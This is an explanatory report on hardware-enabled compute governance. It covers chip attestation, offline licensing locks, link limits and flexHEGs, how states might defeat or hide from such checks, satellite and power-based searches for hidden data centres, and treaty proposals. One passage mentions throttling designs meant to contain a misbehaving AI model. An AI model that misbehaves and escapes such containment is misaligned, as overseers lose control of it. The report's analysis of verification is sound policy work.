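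## Limits and permissions built into the chip

Most of the checks on declared chips need guards, inspectors or a trusted cluster, because a verifier can't rely on what the operator's own machines report. An on-chip mechanism would reduce that need. The chip would sign reports that its owner can't forge, or would stop working when its owner broke a rule.

Current chips already contain many of the parts needed for such controls. According to Ansari, who draws on a report by the research organisation RAND, Nvidia's H100 has a secret key fused into the chip at the factory, a "secure boot" process that rejects firmware the manufacturer hasn't signed, and counters for operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, add that each Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some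 of which can access everything on the chip.

Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and the security features to protect cloud customers from one another. It did not design either to work against the chip's owner. According to RAND's report, the security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

### Attestation

In attestation, a chip signs a statement of its identity and software. As the chip starts up, it computes a hash of the software it loads. It adds a fresh random number from the verifier and signs the result with its secret key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of keys and compares the hash with that of the approved software. If both checks pass, they show that a genuine chip loaded exactly that software.

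The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security are extending this to training. In EQTY Lab's design, the hardware also signs the code and data that the developer loads later, so an auditor with the full logs can check how the developer trained a model. If software inside the secure area did the checking, the auditor would need only a signed certificate and would not see the logs.

Attestation can't stop an owner from running something else and never requesting a statement about it, so the verifier still has to account for the remaining chip-hours. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into SGX, Intel's version of the secure areas, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Petrie and Aarne think software backed by such areas may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. They don't expect it to hold against a sophisticated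 opponent with unlimited physical access to the chips, as a state would have in its own data centres.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides any such scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The licence is a small file that sets a computing budget and an expiry date, signed by whoever is authorised to grant it. The scheme is called "offline" because the chip checks the signature without contacting anyone. The meter subtracts the chip's work from the budget. When the budget or the time runs out, the throttling action slows or stops the chip until its owner loads a new licence.

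Suppose a licence allows each H100 10²⁰ operations a month. A data centre with 10,000 of them could then perform 10²⁴ operations a month and would need ten months to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵. In RAND's version, a chip without a valid licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, the 10,000 chips would do the work of 100 and would need more than three years to reach the threshold.

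An H100 running at 40% of full speed would use up a budget like this in about three days, and the meter would count answers to customers in the same way as training. *Resourced Authority* (2026) points out that the budget has to be in a unit the hardware can count, such as operations, tokens or running time. The hardware cannot count "dangerous training" as such. A regulator could meter the traffic between chips instead, but that traffic also rises when an operator spreads inference over several chips.

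Licensing is therefore better at stopping all work on a chip than at stopping one kind of work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a "controllable pause button", since an authority can halt chips that are already deployed by declining to renew their licences. The pause takes effect only as existing licences expire, which could take a month with 30-day licences.

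Intel's On Demand programme already does something similar by making customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. A treaty's lock has to survive much more expensive attacks than Intel's, because a government that defeats it might gain a military advantage, while a customer who defeats Intel's saves a fee.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of copies of the lock across the chip to make it harder to remove. Each copy, or security block, controls a piece of logic that the chip can't work without. The block generates its own random numbers, so an owner can't reuse an old licence. Ansari reports an estimate of fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, which means 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. He doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attackers who tamper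 with the chip's voltage or deduce its secrets from its power use.

### Limits on the links between chips

In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results, while a chatbot only needs text to go in and out. A limit on link speed exploits this difference. It keeps connections fast within a small group of chips, called a pod, but slows the pod's connection to everything else. Scher and Thiergart give a pod of 128 chips as an example. Ansari mentions a proposal from a US Commerce Department request for comments to allow less than 1 gigabyte per second (GB/s) outside the pod. The H100's fast link carries 900 GB/s.

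If several pods trained a model with 400 billion parameters together, each pod would have to send out a two-byte correction for every parameter, or 800 GB in total, which would take more than 13 minutes at 1 GB/s. If the pods did this after every training step, and a step took ten seconds, the chips would be idle nearly all the time. By comparison, a pod that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, needs only 0.0004 GB/s to send its text. A pod cut off from the others can't do much training by itself, since 128 H100s at 40% of full speed would take about six years to perform 10²⁵ operations.

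But developers have learned to train models with less frequent exchanges of results between computers. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a decentralised training project whose computers synchronised once every 38 minutes. If the pods could work that way, a 13-minute exchange would take up only about a quarter of their time. The largest models that start-ups had trained by such methods had 10 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the methods work for frontier models.

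A regulator could respond by setting a much lower limit. At 0.001 GB/s, the same exchange would take nine days, and the pod's text would still fit within the limit. But loading a new model of that size would also take nine days, and the connection would be too slow for video. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training without harming legitimate scientific computing.

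Scher and Thiergart think inspectors with access to a site could probably impose the limit outside the chip, through minor changes to existing equipment and without seeing anyone's code. This approach would be available much sooner than a new chip, but it would again require inspectors.

### Flexible guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware whose rules can change after the chip has left the factory. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, has two components. The guarantee processor is a small computer between the AI chip and the outside world that can read what passes between them. A secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor and detects tampering. A flexHEG might be used to limit training compute.

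1. The parties with authority over the rules sign one, such as "no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP without approval", and the guarantee processors install it.
2. When a job starts, the operator declares which chips will communicate. Their guarantee processors exchange encryption keys, so that no other chip can join.
3. Each processor tracks the operations on its own chip, and the processors combine their counts.
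4. If the total stays below the limit, they sign a certificate to that effect, which doesn't reveal the exact figure or anything else about the model. If it reaches the limit, they block further work.
5. Every three months or so, each processor has to install the latest update, or it stops its chip from operating.

Step 4 can end with the certificate alone. The parties would then have verification without automatic enforcement, and would have to respond to violations by other means.

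Encrypting the traffic costs some computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 75 operations per byte, so for all the traffic on an H100's fast link the share of the chip's capacity is

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

where the divisor is the chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second. Encrypting everything that passes between the chip and its memory would take about 11%, and encrypting only the slower connection to the wider network about 0.5%. This is one reason why they favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, although it sees less there.

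The enclosure is the harder engineering problem. It might contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change if somebody drills through it. The device would then erase its secret keys and, if the rules required it, destroy the chip, for instance by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. The enclosure must also let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape, and a battery has to keep the sensors running when someone unplugs the device. Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at an unknown cost per device. Verification only requires that tampering leave evidence, but enforcement requires the chip to disable itself before the attacker succeeds.

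Even perfect hardware couldn't detect every misuse. A chip that searches software for security holes does the same calculations whether its user wants to fix the holes or exploit them.

### Ansari's 20 mechanisms

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules on compute. A mechanism can appear more than once if some versions are more developed than others. The taxonomy is separate from Ansari's later ratings of 20 controls on inference.

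| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud records, workload classifiers for cooperative operators, coarse power monitoring, trade-data analysis, physical inspection, cutting off cloud customers, export controls, reporting rules for large training runs |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer checks, location checks by software, chip registries, classifiers that resist evasion, attestation with existing secure areas, link limits outside the chip, wider supply-chain controls |
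| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | On-chip counting of operations, attestation of training runs, proof of training, flexHEGs, off-switches, remote disabling, licences enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear route to a product | Approval of training runs by several parties' keys, link limits inside the chip, political acceptance of remote disabling |

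The mechanisms in the top row don't need a new chip. The mechanisms Ansari considers most useful for verifying a treaty are mostly in the third row, with physical inspection the main exception. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, so they exclude any secret work by chip companies or intelligence agencies.

Prototypes are scarce. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements but doesn't enforce rules. A separate test of an enclosure that detects intruders by radio used only metal probes. Ansari found that nobody had manufactured the flexHEG or the embedded off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) still described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals. It also set out its own chip designs, which would slow AI work to varying degrees instead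 of switching it on or off. These designs are meant to contain a misbehaving AI model, whereas earlier proposals focused on people who shouldn't have the chip.

There are few firm cost estimates. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers could tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation required it and 20% with strong political backing. For 10,000 H100s at $30,000 each, that is $3 million to $6 million, $15 million and $60 million respectively. These are targets for the designers, and nobody knows yet whether a working flexHEG would meet them.

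### Firmware, add-ons and new chips

A firmware update is the fastest way to add a licence requirement to chips that people already own. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Only the manufacturers of the chip's components can sign such firmware, so they would have to cooperate. Owners would also have to install it, and smugglers have a strong reason not to. An owner who has installed it may be able to bypass it with a "voltage glitch", a disturbance timed for the moment when the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the chip lacks the right protection, the glitch can make it accept forged firmware.

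Add-on hardware would take longer but offer better protection. The most promising candidate is a replacement network card, because network cards already carry the traffic between servers, and Amazon already substitutes its own cards in Nvidia systems. Scher and Thiergart think a team could probably design and test an add-on flexHEG in less than two years. Installing it in every large data centre would take additional time.

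Building the mechanism into new chips is the most secure option and the slowest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to all the leading designs would take one to four years. Using Epoch AI's data, they estimate that the old generation of chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new one launches. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years, so a programme that started in December 2026 would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034. Ansari relies on a different estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for deployment, so the same programme would finish in mid-2032 at the earliest.

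Ansari expects chip manufacturing to remain concentrated enough for such a change to be imposed until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. A programme that started now might therefore be just in time. But the replacement estimate is based on the world continuing to buy chips at the recent pace. Old chips stay competitive longer when fewer new ones are made, so an agreement that restricted chip production would also delay the spread of the hardware meant to enforce it.

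### The backdoor objection

Advocates want rules that hold even when no inspector is present. Foster (2025) called for time-limited licences on chips and international cooperation on licensing GPUs in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. Reuters reported in 2025 that Foster was planning a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act requires only the tracking. Petrie and colleagues argue that automatic enforcement would also work on actors that punishment doesn't deter, such as terrorists or states powerful enough to ignore it.

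Nvidia rejects the idea entirely. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, its chief security officer, David Reber, calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The company's chips run in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in data centres, and Reber argues that a switch would give all of these a single point of failure. He cites the precedent of the Clipper Chip, in which security researchers found fundamental flaws. The Semiconductor Industry Association adds in its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) that hurried mandates could undermine global trust in American chips. CCIA, the Cybersecurity Coalition and other industry groups asked Congress to have experts at NIST, the American standards agency, evaluate the options before requiring any of them.

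The buyer knows about the licence and the chip checks it itself, so "backdoor" is a poor description. Somebody who stole the signing key could keep smuggled chips running, which would ruin the scheme, but the key would not give them access to anyone's data. Reber's worry about a single point of failure is better founded. If licences last 30 days and an attack or a political quarrel stops renewals for longer than that, every chip in the scheme slows down or stops. Longer licences leave more time to fix the problem, but also give a smuggler or a forbidden training run more time. Covering only large data centres would exempt scanners and radar, but a hospital whose software runs in the cloud would still be exposed. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the rules could permanently protect certain kinds of work from being forbidden by later updates.

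Some evidence supports the fear of lost sales. After the US government again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip in China, PC Gamer reported that the Chinese internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor. Nvidia denied that it did. The suspicion arose even though no law required such a feature, because buyers of a closed design have only the seller's word for what it contains. A mandatory mechanism that outsiders couldn't inspect would increase that suspicion.

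### Who holds the keys

*Resourced Authority* notes that in a licensing scheme, power lies with whoever holds the key that signs the licences. If that is an American company, the US government can order it to stop renewing a foreign country's licences. Ansari expects many states to find that unacceptable, however good the engineering is.

The usual answer is to share the key among governments. If five governments share it and all five have to sign each renewal, any one of them can shut down the others' chips by refusing. If one signature is enough, each government can renew its own licences forever, so the scheme restrains none of them. Requiring three of the five avoids both problems, but three governments can then act together against the other two. Petrie and colleagues would let a quorum of states approve the rules, and acknowledge that a global system for controlling compute would have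 "significant potential for abuse". They argue that flexHEGs set only to verify, never to enforce, would give states no coercive power that they lack today. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, partly because nobody has settled what happens when a signatory doesn't respond.

The parties also have to trust the hardware. A state laboratory can cut open and rewire a chip, but it can't do this to thousands of them. Ansari worries more about a state inserting a flaw during design or manufacture, because the flaw would be in every chip from that production run. To guard against this, Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. The design of the AI chip itself, which contains trade secrets, could stay private. Another option is to put three guarantee processors from different manufacturers in each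 device and have them vote, so that one manufacturer's backdoor would not be enough to cheat. A compromised processor might still sabotage the chip.

The software needs the same care. In *flexHEG* (2025), Dalrymple, who devised the original concept, cites a project by the American defence research agency DARPA as evidence that programmers can write software without exploitable bugs. Dalrymple's requirements also rule out any hidden surveillance channel, so that the owner, too, can trust the device.

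No arrangement of keys can permanently bind a state that can make its own chips. Petrie and colleagues accept that such a state could gradually leave an agreement by making chips without the guarantee processor.

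## Finding undeclared data centres

Power meters, inspectors and licensing locks can check only the chips that a verifier knows about. A government that meant to break an agreement would probably use chips in an undeclared data centre, which the verifier would first have to find.

Searchers can trace chips through sales and ownership records, or look for buildings that use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. A search needs both methods because the records often show who bought a chip but not where it is now, and satellite images of a building don't show what it contains.

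### How many chips could be missing

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses company accounts, analysts' research and press reports to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. Most are easy to assign to an owner because so few companies buy them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes over 70% of the world's AI computing power to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and about a quarter to Google alone.

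Koopmanschap and Barten used this data in July 2026 to estimate how much computing power could be hidden. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. (Its other figures suggest that these are H100-equivalents, not physical chips.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining chips too, which would leave on the order of a million. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

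The limit is very rough, because one error in the data was as large as the whole stock that might be hidden. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, outdated data on Oracle inflated the "Other" category by about a million H100-equivalents until a correction in April 2026.

Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It uses two methods. The first adds up alleged diversions, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by the volume each one handles, which gives about 700,000. The buyers hid these chips from the US government, but the Chinese government could still declare them under a treaty.

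Comparing a company's chip purchases with an on-site count can reveal that some chips are unaccounted for. Bloomberg, quoted by Epoch AI, reported that the Singapore company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia's checks of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. An investigator would then know that about 50,000 chips may be missing and who last had them, but not where they are.

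### What a satellite image shows

Epoch AI also keeps a catalogue of large AI data centres, which covered 75 sites in August 2026 according to its *AI Data Centers*. The researchers usually learn of a site from the news, a company announcement, social media or another database, then study it using satellite images and any permits they can find. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

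In one case, the researchers had read that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon data centre they knew in Indiana.

The cooling equipment also indicates a site's size, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, so the permitted capacity is

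144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

which almost exactly matches the estimate. The model did much worse at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin. It produced an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Koopmanschap and Barten reported that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15% of the 20.2 million chips. That figure is out of date, as Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier study of large clusters, covered only 10% to 20% of global AI supercomputer performance as of March 2025. A small research group can evidently find far more than 15% if it keeps looking.

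Most of the rest is probably not hidden. Epoch AI focuses on the largest sites, mostly in the United States, and acknowledges missing many below 100 MW. But the companies in its catalogue have generally announced their projects and applied for permits, which a government hiding a data centre would not do. The 46% therefore measures how well researchers can find sites that hardly anyone is trying to conceal.

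The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more sceptical about finding a site whose location is unknown. It argues that satellite images are best for following construction at a known address, because data centre buildings can look too generic for an analyst to pick out. The main features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimetres per pixel, but seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires a resolution finer than 30 centimetres. A recent image that sharp costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, and clouds can obscure the site.

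Monitoring a known site is still useful for checking a declaration. In April 2025, the developer of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

Software could do some of the searching. Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). Their estimate that satellites can reliably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this one open-source study. They point out that the study shows detection is possible at that size but does not rule out detecting smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have much better methods.

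Searching a whole country for data centres is also harder than recognising one in an image. If a program examined 100,000 large buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have 1,000 innocent sites to rule out. Some large sites lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, though each can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and produce more heat.

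### Electricity records

An AI data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, whereas demand from most shops and offices drops after closing time. A utility would notice a new customer using 10 MW around the clock, but it could not tell from the load alone whether the customer was running AI chips.

Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide were larger than 10 MW, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. The American government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Electricity records can therefore produce a list of possible data centres, which satellite images can shorten. A site that uses as much power as a paper mill but looks like a plain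 warehouse would be worth inspecting.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with a detailed verification plan, would make heavy use of evidence about electricity supply. It notes that even publicly available images show the transmission lines that feed aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large data centre. Its drafters think it unlikely that any large data centre now runs on buried lines. They suggest that inspectors might have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre. They also expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence, because it is less sensitive.

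Searching utility records requires the utilities' cooperation, however, and a state hiding a data centre probably controls or regulates the utility that supplies it. The operator can also generate its own power and leave no utility record. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generation could make such self-supply look normal.

On-site power plants are visible from above. Photographs taken from a chartered flight at the end of March 2025 showed gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. By April, aerial images showed 35 turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. Drones and aircraft can capture more detail than satellites and photograph buildings from the side, but their operators must either get permission to enter the airspace or fly without it.

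### Informants and intelligence

People may be the best source on a site that looks ordinary from outside. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and note their strong precedents in other fields. A hidden data centre needs builders, electricians and technicians, as well as suppliers of chillers and generators. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of those suppliers and of chip makers, along with news reports and social media posts about unexplained construction. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would also monitor where AI researchers work, since a secret project would have to recruit some of them.

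All of these leads become scarcer as a site shrinks. A small facility employs fewer people, buys less equipment and attracts less local attention.

Intercepting communications is of limited use for finding undeclared data centres, because the distinctive traffic of a training run passes between chips on the site's internal network. The outside connection carries modest, irregular traffic, such as downloaded data and software updates, and an operator can disconnect the training network from it altogether.

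Ground sensors can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, or vibrations from compressors and fans. They can also detect activity underground, where satellites don't help. But they have to be near the suspected building, so they are useful for confirming a suspicion, not for searching a whole country. An operator can also dampen the vibrations.

### How the signs fade with size

Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of three sizes, assuming that nobody was trying to hide them.

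| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | What else looks similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of its size, though mines and factories use similar power |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size commercial customers |

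Data centres become much harder to detect below 10 MW, more because of the economics of cooling than the quality of satellite cameras. Cooling towers are worth their cost only above about 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building is suspicious.

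A site with a tenth as many chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container with a type of air-conditioning unit found on 43% of American commercial buildings. A clearer photograph would not help identify it, because nothing about the outside is unusual.

### When somebody is hiding the site

An operator who expects a search can avoid many of these signs, for example by moving into an existing factory, generating power on site or going underground. Baker and colleagues write that underwater data centres would be hard to find through satellite images and inspections. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the upper end would be hard to hide because it would need about 100 MW, but they stress that there has been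 little research on deliberate concealment.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's chips. The group estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, first by finding the giant data centres and then by following customer records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC.

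The group's analysis, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, assumes that the United States carries out its part competently and that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal. Under those assumptions, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence, or 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The forecasters' median estimate of hidden compute at the time of the deal is higher, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because they expect the world to have far more chips by then. That figure does not subtract hidden chips that searchers might find later.

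Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of a million chips is about 5% of today's stock, several times the forecasters' share. The figures differ partly because Epoch AI works from public information, while the scenario gives governments full access to sales records. The forecasters also had different intuitions about covert projects, and they say their uncertainty is substantial. Neither figure should reassure a government that considers a few hundred thousand hidden chips dangerous.

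### Which thresholds a search can support

The lower the compute threshold, the smaller the sites that searchers have to find. An H100 running at 40% utilisation of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Dividing a training run's total operations by that number gives the number of chips needed to complete it in that time.

| Training run | H100s needed for 100 days | Approximate power | Reliably visible if nobody hides it? |
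|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 29 MW | Yes |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 2.9 MW | No |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.29 MW | No |

Satellites could therefore help to enforce a limit at California's threshold but not at the EU's. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed specify a threshold above which training would be banned. Two set it at 10²⁷ FLOP. A training run of that size would take 290,000 H100s for 100 days and would be hard to hide even with great effort. The other two set it at 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP. The strictest proposal, the treaty with the smelter inspections, would also monitor clusters above 16 H100s. A cluster just above that limit draws about as much power as a few household ovens, so only chip records or informants could reveal it.

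Even a 10²⁶ FLOP training run is easier to hide than the table suggests, because a developer can use fewer chips for longer. A site with 10,000 H100s, at the limit of what can be detected, would finish the run in about 290 days. Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Using them would cut the time to about 145 days.

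Newer chips also do more computing with the same amount of power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in late 2028. At the same ratios, a 10 MW site could run about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 22,900 in late 2028. At the speed used in the table, 22,900 could perform 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, in about four months. If satellites still can't identify data centres of 10 MW by then, a hidden site could cross that threshold without standing out in satellite images.

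Training spread over several sites weakens rules based on cluster size, because no single site has to be large.

### Why it helps to track chips early

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and buildings but expect tracking chips to be more reliable, partly because so few companies make them. A registry that covers every new chip also keeps the stock of hidden chips from growing.

The benefit of tracking chips depends heavily on when it starts. Suppose that 1 million of today's 20 million H100-equivalents are hidden, and that the world's stock doubles every year for three years, to 160 million. If 5% of new chips are also hidden, the hidden stock grows to 8 million. If tracking starts now and covers every new chip, the hidden stock stays at 1 million, or 0.6% of the total.

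A million untracked chips would still be dangerous. If they could all work together at 40% of full speed, they would perform 10²⁶ operations in three days. But they would age and break down, and their owner could not replace them with tracked chips. Investigators would also have a fixed stock to look for, and could account for more of it over time by working through old sales records.

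## Proposals for international agreements and how they would be enforced

Tracking chips from the factory onward would limit how many a state could hide, but governments are unlikely to open their factories and data centres to foreign monitoring without an agreement. Researchers have drafted several such agreements, and the most lenient would allow a thousand times as much training compute as the strictest.

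The strictest proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do so safely, which the researchers think could take decades. A separate proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a licence for runs from 10²⁵ FLOP up to that limit.

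Two other designs leave the limit to governments and concentrate on verification: the 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the measures in all six designs. Koopmanschap also co-wrote the Al Ramiah proposal.

| Proposal | Banned | Licensed or monitored | Main means of verification |
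|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; further training of older models above 10²³ | Training above 10²² FLOP; clusters above 16 H100s | Monitored sites for all large clusters, inspectors, re-running of declared work, intelligence |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Training above 10²⁵ FLOP | No level given | Inspectors, cameras, licences in firmware, production tracking |
| Miotti and colleagues | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP; speeds above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Inspectors, chip registry, satellites, customer checks, kill switches |
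| Aguirre | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP; speeds above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Proofs of training, chip registry, production tracking, kill switches |
| Baker and colleagues | Left open | Use of thousands of AI chips for several months | Six layers, half of them technical and half based on people |
| Harack and colleagues | Left open | Left open | Inspectors, cameras, devices on and beside the chips, proofs of training, factory inspections |

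Miotti and Aguirre would ban training runs of the same size but set different speed limits. Miotti's limit is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the combined speed of 10,000 H100s running at full capacity, which would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations. Aguirre's limit allows ten times as many chips, enough to perform 10²⁷ operations in just under four months.

A developer that matched Llama 3.1 405B's training compute in mid-2024 and quadrupled it every year would reach even 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2026.

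Neither Al Ramiah's proposal nor Aguirre's includes any of the measures that Koopmanschap and Barten list for finding hidden data centres. The omission matters less for Aguirre's plan, because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is much harder to hide than one of 10²⁵.

### The MIRI draft in operation

The MIRI draft would give each country that joins 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s and register its location, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. The country would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. If Japan joined, for example, it would have to register a Japanese company's 40 H100s in an office as well as the 5,000 in its data centre.

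The 5,000 chips can stay where they are, under the same owner, once the site meets the monitoring requirements. The 40 in the office must move to a monitored site, and the staff use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. To sell any chips, the company must give the international authority 14 days' notice and get its approval for the transfer. Broken chips count as working until somebody certifies their destruction, so nobody can report chips as scrap and then repair them in secret.

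Inspectors have continuous access to the data centre, because 5,000 H100s could pass the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in just over two days (using the draft treaty's assumptions of 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation). Cameras, power and network measurements, and re-runs of declared work supplement the inspectors. Where these checks cannot give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. Military and intelligence sites may get lighter physical inspection and more automated checks, which makes the treaty easier to sign but also creates an obvious place to cheat.

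The company can keep selling access to existing models. It can also train small models without permission, using up to 10²² FLOP, which takes 16 H100s about a week. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it must show the authority all its code and training data and may use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is forbidden, although the authority can make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

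Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as the draft treaty permits. The drafters estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded the limit by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. Since nobody can recall published weights, the treaty lets people keep running these models but limits further training of them to 10²³ FLOP.

The 120-day deadline looks too short. In their own appendix, the drafters expect governments to register clusters of 10,000 H100s on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

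#### Research and chip production

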